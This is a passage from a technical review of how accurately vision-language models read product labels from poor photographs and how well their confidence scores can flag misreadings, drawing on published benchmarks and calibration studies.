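The 2025 preprint, also by Garg, Tang and colleagues, describes the survey in detail. About 77% of respondents used AI tools to identify products at least once a week. Roughly two-thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and more than 45% said the same about a medicine label. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about difficulty said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most respondents needed two or three photos.

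Respondents rated how often they encountered different errors, from 1 for never to 6 for very frequently. Missing critical information had the highest average, at 3.82, followed by partly correct descriptions at 3.32, inaccurate ones at 3.24 and completely invented ones at 2.66. One respondent's tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Another had received medicine names "completely different" from those on the packet. More than half said they checked product descriptions with a sighted person rarely or less often. The ratings rely on memory and leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the true frequencies may be higher.

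Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 photos of single products from VizWiz, a collection of images by blind photographers. Of these, 729 were clear and 1,130 had defects such as blur, bad framing (part of the product outside the picture) or rotation of more than 45 degrees. They left out any product they couldn't identify themselves. They asked each model to caption the photos and marked a caption correct only if it included the right product type, brand and variety. Four researchers graded all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them.

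| Defects in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
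| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All photos with defects | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The last row also includes 87 photos with other defects or combinations. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, failed on 11 of the 729 clear photos (1.5%) and 284 of the 1,130 poor ones (25%). Nearly 60% of the poor photos had more than one defect, and GPT-4.1 got 69.4% of those right.

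In a statistical model of all the captions, blur reduced the odds of a correct caption by 88%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. The corresponding drops in accuracy are smaller. For GPT-4.1 and a flat label without a large panel of text, estimated accuracy is about 97% without defects and 82% with blur.

Curved labels did little harm. With clear photos, GPT-4.1 was right on 98.8% of products with rounded labels, compared with 98.3% of products with neither a rounded label nor a large text panel. The effect of glare is still unknown, because very few photos were marked as too bright and the researchers left brightness out of the statistical analysis. The study is therefore somewhat reassuring about the curve of the SHIFT bottle's label, but not about the reflection on the F.

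The figures don't directly measure error rates for brand names. The graders allowed minor spelling mistakes, so they might have accepted MARLOW for MARLOWE. However, they rejected captions with the right brand but a missing flavour, and blur seemed to affect large brand names less than small print. Sighted sellers probably also take fewer bad photos. The comparison between clear and poor photos still gives a marketplace reason to ask sellers for a new picture when the first one is blurry or cuts off the label.

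### Familiar brands in place of printed ones

Some of the wrong captions in the study name a different brand:

| Product | Defect | Wrong brands in the captions |
|---|---|---|
| Sprite Zero | Framing | Dr Pepper (GPT-4.1), Pepsi (the other three) |
| Select Choice granola bars | Rotation | Quaker (Gemini and Molmo), Chewy (Llama) |
| Bigelow tea | Rotation | Bickford's (GPT-4.1), BIGZIONY (Llama), Land O'Lakes (Molmo) |
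| Great Value kidney beans | Blur | Dole (Gemini), Honeysuckle Hill (Molmo) |

Several of these errors are what one would expect from a prior that favours famous brands. Gemini's caption for the granola bars includes the correct name from the box, "SELECT CHOICE", but still gives the brand as Quaker. A shop that asked only for the brand would miss this conflict, while asking for all visible text as well would expose it.

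The same tendency can help when the product is well known. When a photo of Tide Pods cut off part of the name, GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the missing letters correctly. The tendency causes misreadings when a product only resembles a well-known one.

BIGZIONY is harder to explain this way, since it's neither a common word nor a famous brand. Llama probably read some of the letters on the pod and made up the rest. A spell-checker might catch BIGZIONY, but it would accept Quaker and Dole.

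### When letters are unreadable

If glare completely hides a letter, even a better model can't read it from that photo alone. The model can guess the letter from context or report that it is unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that rewards models for reporting unreadable text. The test has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with blur or other damage added to the text that contains the answer.

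In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely hidden "t" and "i". The model should include the "e", which a person could still recognize, but leave a space for the hidden letters. Returning "Beautiful" counts as an error even though it is the original word. This is the right standard for brand names, where the most likely letters are often wrong, though it seems harsh for an English word.

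The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's characters match the correct ones:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 34 | 26 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| Model trained by He and colleagues | 55 | 61 | 57 | 58 |

GPT-4o's low scores, including 23% on clear characters, probably come in part from the unusual task of sorting characters by legibility, so the 23% is not the share of clear characters it can read. It scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, and on a standard test of questions about text in scenes, it matched the model that He and colleagues trained.

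He et al. used training to improve how a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, handles damaged text. They showed it worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for copying legible characters and leaving out unreadable ones. Its performance on ordinary text barely changed. Part of the improvement on damaged text may come from familiarity, because the training and test images come from the same collection of receipts. Still, the result suggests that filling gaps with guesses is partly a tendency that training can change.

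For a shop, a reading of "SHI_T" would be much more useful than "SHIT" with a score of 0.88. Because the gap marks a missing letter, the software can ask the seller for another photo.

### Answers that ignore the image

Zhang tested how much a model's answer depends on the relevant part of the image. The questions came from existing tests and asked, for example, whether a picture contains a spoon. Software located the spoon and blurred it heavily. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using a measure called the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI):

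$$\text{VSI} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ with the original image and $q_k$ its probability with the blurred one. If blurring doesn't change the probabilities, the index is 0. Zhang calls an answer insensitive if the index is below 0.05. An answer can still count as insensitive if its probabilities change somewhat. For example, if "yes" drops from 90% to 80%, with "no" making up the rest, the index is 0.037.

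Across six open models and three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive. The models may still have used the images, since only 6% of answers were insensitive when Zhang blurred entire images in a test of one model. The rest of the scene may often be enough to suggest an answer, as when a bowl of soup on a table suggests a spoon.

Zhang also tested whether the vision encoders' output reflected the blur. On 83 samples with insensitive answers, a simple classifier using each encoder's output was right about whether the image was blurred 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' most likely token changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases. Zhang concludes that visual information reaches the encoder but often doesn't influence the answer. However, an encoder's output can show that a region is blurry without containing enough detail to identify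 what was there, so the experiment doesn't show that the encoders captured the right answer and the models failed to use it.

Insensitive answers can be both wrong and confident. Zhang took the least sensitive fifth of the answers in each test and counted the wrong ones with above-median confidence. These confident errors typically made up 25% to 30% of that fifth on HallusionBench, which includes charts and visual illusions, but 5% to 15% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. Zhang used a separate median for each model and test, so these percentages don't show how many errors would pass a fixed threshold such as 0.95.

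In a stricter count, three models were all wrong, confident and insensitive on only 11 questions. Zhang shows six of these, and every model's confidence was above 0.99 on all six. The models denied that visible objects were there or got colours wrong. At least those six answers would have been published under a threshold of 0.99, and agreement among the three models would have made them look even safer. More generally, an answer that was insensitive in one model tended to be insensitive in others, so a second model is not a fully independent check.

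Insensitivity alone is a poor sign of error. On the POPE benchmark, the model Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of its least sensitive answers and none of its most sensitive ones. On a test of basic visual details, it was wrong on 15% of its least sensitive answers and 25% of its most sensitive ones.

None of these questions involves copying a label, and blur that makes letters illegible may leave a spoon recognizable, so the percentages can't be applied to product listings. A shop could run the same experiment on its own photos by blurring the brand name and asking the model to identify it again. If the model gives the same brand with the same confidence, it must be relying on something else, such as the colour of the package or the shape of the bottle. Those cues may be enough to identify a can of Coca-Cola, but they are less reliable for a small brand in a generic bottle.

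### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Garg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released several models since. Newer models may well read small or distorted text better, so a shop shouldn't assume that its current model will fail on 25% of poor photos.

A larger model alone may not solve the problem. In Zhang's tests, the Qwen2.5-VL model with 32 billion parameters gave at least as large a share of insensitive answers as the version with 7 billion. Even a newer model with better vision would have to guess a letter that glare has erased or leave a gap, depending on its training and the prompt. Garg and colleagues told the models in their prompt to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guesses. A shop's prompt could explicitly allow "unreadable" as an answer.

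The simplest check is to photograph a few hundred products twice, once well and once badly, and run both sets through the model the shop plans to use. The products should include names with odd spellings and names that resemble famous brands. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### Offensive words

Unlike "FRESSH", "SHIFT" is a common word, and a model trained on general text is unlikely to predict "SHIT Citrus Cleaner". The more likely cause of the misreading is the glare on the bottle, which hides the F and leaves letters that spell the offensive word.

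Suppose the image favours SHIT over SHIFT by 20 to 1 and the prior favours SHIFT by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for SHIT, or 80%. If safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful or offensive output, cuts those odds by a factor of ten, they fall to 0.4 to 1, and the probability of SHIT drops to 29%. The model would then probably read the bottle correctly, as SHIFT.

The same reluctance could make the model misread the novelty mug. If the photo is so blurry that both words fit it equally well, and the word "HAPPENS" makes SHIT ten times as likely as SHIFT, the model would read the mug correctly 91% of the time without safety training and 50% with it.

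These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be in either direction. Liu, He, Garg and Zhang were all measuring other things, so their results don't show whether models are biased towards or against offensive words. Safety training might have a small or a large effect when a model is only copying text from a label.

A shop could test whether a model avoids offensive words by using pairs of labels that differ by one letter. It would print SHIFT and SHIT in the same font, add the same glare or blur to both, and count how often the model misreads each word as the other. A harmless pair such as COAST and COST would show how often the model drops or adds a letter when neither word is offensive. If the model misreads SHIFT as SHIT less often than COAST as COST, and SHIT as SHIFT more often than COST as COAST, it probably avoids the offensive word. The words also differ in how common they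 are, so the shop would need to repeat the comparison with many pairs.

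## Calibration studies: whether confidence scores track correct readings

A confidence threshold filters out bad guesses only if the score drops when the model guesses. Researchers have tested whether this happens with text in photographs, pictures of food, tissue samples and geometry problems, and they disagree about which score works best.

### Text in photographs

Yao and colleagues came closest to the shop's problem. They tested how well two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, could tell when to decline questions about text in images. The questions came from four benchmarks:

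- OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions covering many kinds of reading.
- SEED-Bench-2-Plus has about 2,300 questions on charts, maps and web pages.
- HierText uses photographs of everyday scenes and documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and people checked them.
- EgoTextVQA asks about text in short videos, here filmed while driving.

The main measure was abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. As a baseline, a system that withheld every answer would score 0.557, because Qwen got about 44% of the OCRBench v2 questions right.

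Two of the study's other measures show what each method would mean for a gate. Effective reliability adds a point for each correct answer given, subtracts one for each wrong answer given, and divides by the total number of questions. If $a$ is the accuracy among the answers given, then

$$\text{effective reliability} = \text{coverage} \times (2a - 1)$$

For token probability, effective reliability is 0.108 and $a$ is 0.732, so coverage is 0.108/0.464, or 23%. The same calculation gives the other rows for Qwen on OCRBench v2:

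| Method | Abstention accuracy | Coverage | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.665 | 23% | 26.8% |
| Verbalized confidence, 1 to 5 | 0.592 | 29% | 44.0% |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.677 | 16% | 13.2% |
| Copy of the model trained to judge answers | 0.768 | 41% | 24.5% |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.789 | 41% | 21.9% |

Verbalized confidence was the weakest of the five. Self-consistency had the lowest error rate but kept only one answer in six, partly because of where its threshold fell. All these error rates are far too high for a shop, but many of the questions are much harder than copying a brand name.

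The probes, which read the model's internal state, did best on average. Yao and colleagues report a 7.6% improvement over the best baseline, but the probes' lead over each model's strongest baseline is smaller, at 0.750 to 0.722 for Qwen and 0.727 to 0.714 for Gemma. On HierText, probably the benchmark most like product photographs, the probes scored lower than the trained judge on Qwen (0.709 to 0.749) and lower than self-consistency on Gemma (0.715 to 0.771).

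One baseline used a prompt that instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Qwen still answered every question, and Gemma answered at least 93% of the questions on each benchmark. This suggests that allowing "unreadable" in a shop's prompt may not be enough to make a small model use it. The training that He and colleagues used to make a model leave gaps for illegible letters looks more promising.

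### How a probe works

As a VLM writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. The most accurate version in the study works like this:

1. Run the VLM on images with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong, with partial credit where the benchmark allows it.
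2. For each layer $\ell$, average the hidden states of the $m$ tokens in the answer:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{h}_j^{(\ell)}$$

3. Train a separate small neural network on each layer's averages to predict the marks.
4. Keep the five layers whose networks do best on a validation set.
5. For a new image, let the five networks vote on whether to trust the answer.

The probes don't change the VLM and need only one pass over the image, whereas self-consistency needs several. A second version uses attention instead of hidden states, recording how much weight each part of the model gave to the image while generating the answer.

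A majority vote gives only a yes or a no, so the shop has no threshold to adjust. To keep errors within 2%, it would need a finer score, such as the average of the five networks' outputs. It should also probe the brand field separately from the title, because averaging hidden states over a long title could hide a problem with one token, much as averaging token probabilities does.

On three of the four benchmarks, the most informative layers were in the middle of the model, around layers 15 to 20 for Qwen and 20 to 30 for Gemma. Signs of uncertainty can therefore be easier to detect there than near the output, where the model produces token probabilities.

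### Probes on unfamiliar images

Yao and colleagues tested the probes trained on HierText on altered versions of the same benchmark. The researchers covered text with white boxes, added visual noise, asked about text that wasn't there, or began the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Average abstention accuracy was 0.825, higher than on the original images in most cases. The white boxes may have raised that score, because a model can rarely read covered text correctly, so a probe that rejected every answer would do well. Glare on one letter of a bottle's label is harder to judge because the other letters are still legible.

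Moving to a different benchmark was much harder. The table shows Qwen's average abstention accuracy on the three benchmarks that played no part in training the probes or choosing the threshold for self-consistency:

| Trained or tuned on | Self-consistency | Hidden-state probes | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.646 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.601 |
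| HierText | 0.648 | 0.631 | 0.641 |
| EgoTextVQA | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.639 |

Probes trained on the large, varied OCRBench v2 transferred best, while those trained on charts, maps and web pages did badly on other data. Self-consistency had the best or joint-best average on unfamiliar data in six of the eight pairings of two models with four training sets.

A shop shouldn't expect a probe trained on someone else's images to work on its catalogue. It would have to annotate its own photographs, train the probe on some of them, and keep others for testing. OCRBench v2 supplied about 6,000 training questions. Most of a shop's product labels will be easy to read, so a random sample of 6,000 might contain few misreadings for the probe to learn from.

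### Token probability and verbalized confidence on food photographs

Ferdous compared two scores on the same answers from Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, both small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Each model chose the name of a dish from four options for 100 photographs, in their original state and with six kinds of damage at three levels of severity, for a total of 1,900 answers per model.

Qwen's verbalized confidence hardly moved. Its average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one in which the model was right only 22% of the time. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better:

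| Condition | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weak evidence because it includes only one wrong answer. Its AUROC of 0.92 means that this answer scored below about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous calls the advantage of token probability statistically robust in four conditions, but in three of them the model made only one mistake. The confidence intervals come from resampling the same answers, so they don't account for how a different mistake would have scored. The rows with 7 to 13 mistakes are more convincing, and token probability has a clear advantage in all of them.

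SmolVLM did worse. Its token probability had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, and several of the results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. When asked for a confidence figure in a small pilot, it produced a number in only one of five attempts.

Both scores failed on very dark photographs. Qwen's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points from the original photos, while its average token probability fell by less than 6. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before running the model. A shop can easily measure brightness and ask the seller for another photo if the first is too dark.

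Recalibration made the confidence scores less reliable on very dark photos. The model had been underconfident on undamaged photos, so temperature scaling fitted on them raised its scores and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark photos, the same correction increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. A shop that calibrates on studio pictures and then accepts photos from sellers could have the same problem.

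The glare in this test brightened the whole picture, so it doesn't imitate a reflection that hides one letter. The model also chose from four options that included the correct dish, whereas a shop's model has no such list when it reads invented brand names.

### A model that nearly always answers 95

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, between MedGemma 27B, a medical model, and Gemma 3 27B, the general model it was built on. Each model sorted microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The main set had 10,004 images, and a second set, from other patients, had 7,180.

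MedGemma was right on only 40.6% of the main set and Gemma on only 35.5%. Gemma's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 on that set, while MedGemma's was 0.499, no better than chance. MedGemma gave the same confidence score, 95, for about 96% of the images, so a threshold can barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Telling MedGemma to lower its confidence in ambiguous cases had no useful effect, as its average confidence only went from 0.9518 to 0.9511. A restructured prompt with step-by-step rules raised the AUROC to 0.61 on the main set and 0.65 on the second, but the model was right only about 27% of the time with this prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen their original prompt for the quality of its labels and looked at confidence only afterwards. A shop that tunes a prompt for accuracy should also check the confidence scores, since a prompt that improves reading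 can make the scores less useful for deciding what to publish.

### Token probabilities for the same tissue images

Sinhal and colleagues also examined the first token of each label, such as "smooth" for smooth muscle, on about 2,000 images from each set. The server returned the 20 most likely tokens at that position. The researchers kept those that matched one of the nine tissue types and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

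For Gemma, token probability was about as good as verbalized confidence, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.690 compared with 0.701 and 0.709. For MedGemma, it was unreliable. When token probability was used to choose which images to accept, their accuracy, averaged over every possible amount of review, was 0.049 higher than with random choice on the main set but 0.056 lower on the second.

Even the gain on the main set may be partly due to the 20-token limit. Suppose the chosen type has a probability of 0.30, another has 0.10, and the rest add up to 0.05. The chosen type's correct share is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. If the rest fall outside the top 20 tokens, the calculated share rises to 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. On images where all nine types were in the top 20, MedGemma's score did worse than random selection.

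On the second set, token probability failed when all the labels were ranked together, because MedGemma's probabilities were not comparable across labels. Among the images that MedGemma labelled as background, token probability separated right from wrong very well, with an AUROC of 0.904. For fat tissue it was 0.880. But MedGemma gave its "smooth muscle" labels an average probability of 0.942, and only 13% of them were right. Its background and fat labels averaged 0.805 and 0.840, and 88% of those were right. A single threshold of 0.90 would tend to accept incorrect smooth muscle labels and reject correct background and fat labels.

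The same thing could happen in a shop if a model reads many unfamiliar names as one famous brand with high confidence. Separate thresholds for different groups of readings would help if each group is large enough to calibrate. The medical result is somewhat uncertain because the second set came from only 25 tissue slides, and images from the same slide resemble each other.

### Changing the prompt instead of repeating it

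Repeating a question gives a self-consistency score only if the answers can vary. Sinhal and colleagues used a setting that makes the model output its most likely token every time, so they varied the prompt. One version added clinical context, another asked the model to pay attention to the tissue's architecture, and a third gave step-by-step rules.

All five prompts produced the same answer for an estimated 10.8% of the images in the main set, and 78.1% of those answers were right. When no more than two prompts gave the same answer, the most common answer was right only 17.6% of the time. Agreement was a better guide to correctness than MedGemma's verbalized confidence.

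Most of the benefit came from the restructured prompt, which was also the least accurate. The advantage over random choice was 0.123 with all five prompts and 0.033 without the restructured one. Adding more prompts similar to the original did little. In a separate test, prompts that reworded the same instructions gave an advantage of 0.100 on the main set and 0.054 on the second.

The researchers also sent each of the five prompts ten times with a plain grey image. Every prompt returned "background" with a confidence of 100 all ten times. With no image, four of the five prompts returned normal bowel tissue as the answer. Repeated answers can therefore agree perfectly even when there is nothing to see.

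For a product label, one prompt could ask for the brand, a second for every visible word, and a third for the brand letter by letter. If glare completely hides the F in SHIFT, all three may still return SHIT. The three prompts are more likely to expose an error like Gemini's "Quaker" on the Select Choice box, where the model had the right words available but filled in the wrong field. Each extra prompt requires another query.

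### Why the results for token probability conflict

Token probability did very well on food, moderately well on scene text and badly for MedGemma on tissue. The form of the answer may explain the difference. When a model chooses a label from a list, the probability of its first token is close to the probability of the whole answer. Free text leaves more room for uncertainty. For example, a correct "500 ml" might compete with "500ml" and "500 mL", so a low probability may reflect uncertainty about formatting. Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can also hide one low-probability token.

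This explanation fits the gap between the food study and the scene-text study, but the rest of the evidence doesn't fit so well:

| Study | Model | Form of answer | Did token probability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B | Dish name, from four options | Strongly, except in the dark |
| Sinhal and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | First token of one of nine labels | Moderately |
| Sinhal and colleagues | MedGemma 27B | First token of one of nine labels | Not reliably |
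| Yao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Free text | Moderately |

MedGemma is the clearest counterexample because its score came from a single token that identified the label. The dish names also weaken the case, since many of them take several tokens and Ferdous averaged over all those tokens.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in the scene-text study, on 2,000 short answers to everyday questions about pictures. The average token probability was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. The paper concludes that the score had no value for deciding which answers to accept on this task. Tiny differences near 1 might still rank some answers correctly, but any ordinary threshold would accept everything. The same model's token probability had at least some value on the free-text questions, which is the opposite of what the explanation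 predicts.

The form of the answer explains at most part of the difference between the studies' results. The model and the task seem to matter at least as much, and the studies differ in both. They also use different measures, so an AUROC of 0.92 can't be compared directly with an abstention accuracy of 0.67.

A shop could test the explanation by showing one model the same labels twice, first asking it to read the brand freely and then to choose from a list that includes the right name. If the AUROC of the token probability is much higher with the list, the form of the answer matters. Brand names fall somewhere between open-ended and multiple-choice answers, because the model writes them freely but usually only one spelling is right.

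### How post-training can inflate confidence

A model first learns to predict text by training on enormous collections of it. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers people want, which is called post-training. Post-training can disturb the model's token probabilities because it rewards giving those answers rather than predicting text accurately.

Take a large number of blurry labels that look alike. In 70% of cases the brand is FRESSH, and in 30% it is FRESH. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to FRESSH. The first stage of training rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, which averages

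$$0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q = 0.7$, so the best prediction matches the true frequency. Now suppose post-training gives the model one point for each correct reading and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy is to write FRESSH every time, with a token probability of 1, and be wrong on 30% of the labels. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the effect is rarely this extreme.

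Older research found signs of this problem in text models but drew different conclusions about the remedy. According to Ferdous, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that verbalized confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. That finding helped make verbalized confidence popular in later work on vision-language models, though Ferdous's own results suggest the opposite.

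The recent evidence on VLMs is suggestive. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* names instruction training as a possible reason for the near-constant 0.999. Instruction training would also explain why probes did best in the middle layers, if post-training mostly changes the later layers. MedGemma's verbalized confidence was much less informative than Gemma's, but Sinhal and colleagues don't attribute the difference to medical training alone, because they couldn't confirm which versions their server was running. Both models had also gone through instruction training. A cleaner test would measure the same VLM's token probabilities on the same labels before and after post-training.

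### Training a model to give better confidence figures

Post-training can also improve confidence scores if the reward includes them. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to give one confidence score for visual perception and another for reasoning. If a model misreads a number on a chart but calculates correctly, only its perception score should be low.

The method combines the two figures with a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower one:

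$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

With 0.4 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning, the result is 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.65. Training then subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

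$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

In this part of the reward, the average penalty is smallest when the confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.70 and 0.27 at a confidence of 0.95.

Confidence in the model's description of an image needs its own target, but nobody had labelled whether each description was accurate, so Xiao and colleagues built a substitute from two measurements. They hid 80% of the image and recorded how much the model's token probabilities changed, which is similar to Zhang's blurring test. They also measured how evenly the probabilities were spread across possible tokens. The target is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

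They trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics, geometry and logic:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best competing method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
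| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best competing method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Competing methods that use a single confidence score also achieve much of the improvement over the original models. Splitting the score in two had little effect by itself. On the smaller model, the ECE went from 0.167 to 0.164 and the AUROC fell slightly. The gains came after the researchers added the separate target for visual confidence.

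One test measured confidence on problems that depend on images, with and without those images. The original model's average confidence was 0.926 with the images and still 0.698 without them. After training, it was 0.834 with the images and 0.218 without them. A shop would want a model's confidence to drop like this when a label is unreadable.

A partly readable label could be harder. On the SHIFT bottle, the reading "SHIT" depends on the image, and the model's uncertainty may be low because of the letters that are visible. Both conditions raise the visual target even though the reading is wrong. The penalty for wrong answers would lower the combined confidence only if training included enough errors of this kind. None of the 13 benchmarks tests copying text.

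### Whether the confidence depends on the answer

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the confidence of models trained with VL-Calibration often depended little on what the models had just written. On the 4B models, the researchers replaced only the description of the image with a different one, then compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after. They measured the change on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 and counted 0.1 or less as little change.

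About 40% of these replacements made little difference in the original model, compared with 82% to 90% after VL-Calibration training. Replacing the final answer made little difference in 58% to 72% of cases before training and 78% to 89% after.

The researchers then hid parts of the model's text from it before it gave its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid more, but rose again when they hid all of the text. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" didn't consistently lower confidence.

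Another test used pairs of solutions, one correct and the other with a single error in the image description, the reasoning or the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original 4B model's confidence averaged 0.059 higher for the correct solution. After VL-Calibration, the difference was 0.053. Errors in the image description had the least effect. If this carries over to labels, replacing "SHIFT" with "SHIT" in the model's description might change its confidence by only a few percentage points.

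It may seem strange that the same training improved both ECE and AUROC. The explanation is that a score can rank readings by how difficult the photo is without checking the reading at all. Suppose half of a shop's photos are clear and half are blurry. The model reads 98% of the clear labels correctly and 70% of the blurry ones, and it gives every clear photo a score of 0.98 and every blurry one 0.70:

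| Photos | Score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear | 0.98 | 490 | 10 |
| 500 blurry | 0.70 | 350 | 150 |

This score is perfectly calibrated. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.76, which happens to match the average for VL-Calibration. A threshold of 0.90 would publish half of the readings, and 2% of those would be wrong, compared with 16% of all readings. The score is useful, but it can't separate the 10 wrong readings of clear photos from the 490 right ones, so all 10 would be published, even if one misread SHIFT as an offensive word.

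Yang and colleagues' results therefore give more reason to distrust individual scores than to stop using a confidence threshold. A score that mostly reflects difficulty is also likely to fail when the usual signs of difficulty change, for instance when a brand prints its name in unusual lettering on a sharp, well-lit package. To catch those errors, the shop needs a check that depends on the reading itself, such as comparing it with the seller's description.

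### Which models provide token probabilities

Token probabilities can be used only if the vendor returns them, and a probe needs the model's hidden states, which in practice means running an open model.

Access to token probabilities from commercial models has been uneven for some time. According to Ferdous, a 2025 study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus relied on verbalized confidence because it had no such access. The forum reports about OpenAI's and Google's models suggest that access doesn't always improve with newer models.

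Before designing a gate based on token probability, a shop should send a test request with a real product photo, its actual prompt and the structured output it plans to use. A successful plain-text test isn't enough. The shop should also note how many alternative tokens it receives. The simple averages need only the probability of the token the model wrote, but a comparison between several candidate brands can be affected by the same cut-off as the tissue study.

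An open model gives the shop more control, especially on its own servers. A server run by someone else can change without notice. Sinhal and colleagues sent the same prompt and images to a university server in separate sessions, and 54 of 1,800 labels changed in the main set and none in the second. A shop that uses a remote model should keep a few hundred labelled photos and run them regularly to catch changes in the readings or scores.

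### From tissue and road signs to product labels

The medical percentages don't transfer to shops, because a tissue type isn't printed on the image the way a brand name is. A model that identifies 41% of tissue images may copy almost every clear brand name correctly. But a shop can look for the same kinds of failure. It can check in an afternoon whether its model gives nearly every reading the same confidence, or whether one group of readings has high confidence scores but is usually wrong.

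Driving scenes are closer to product images because they contain printed text. Yao and colleagues use the example of a speed limit of 50 misread as 60 to explain why such errors matter. But speed limits come from a short list of numbers in standard lettering, while a brand name can have any spelling and appear in almost any font. Their results on HierText, which mixes street scenes and documents, are probably a better guide. The best method there differed between the two models, so the shop will have to compare methods on the model it intends to use.

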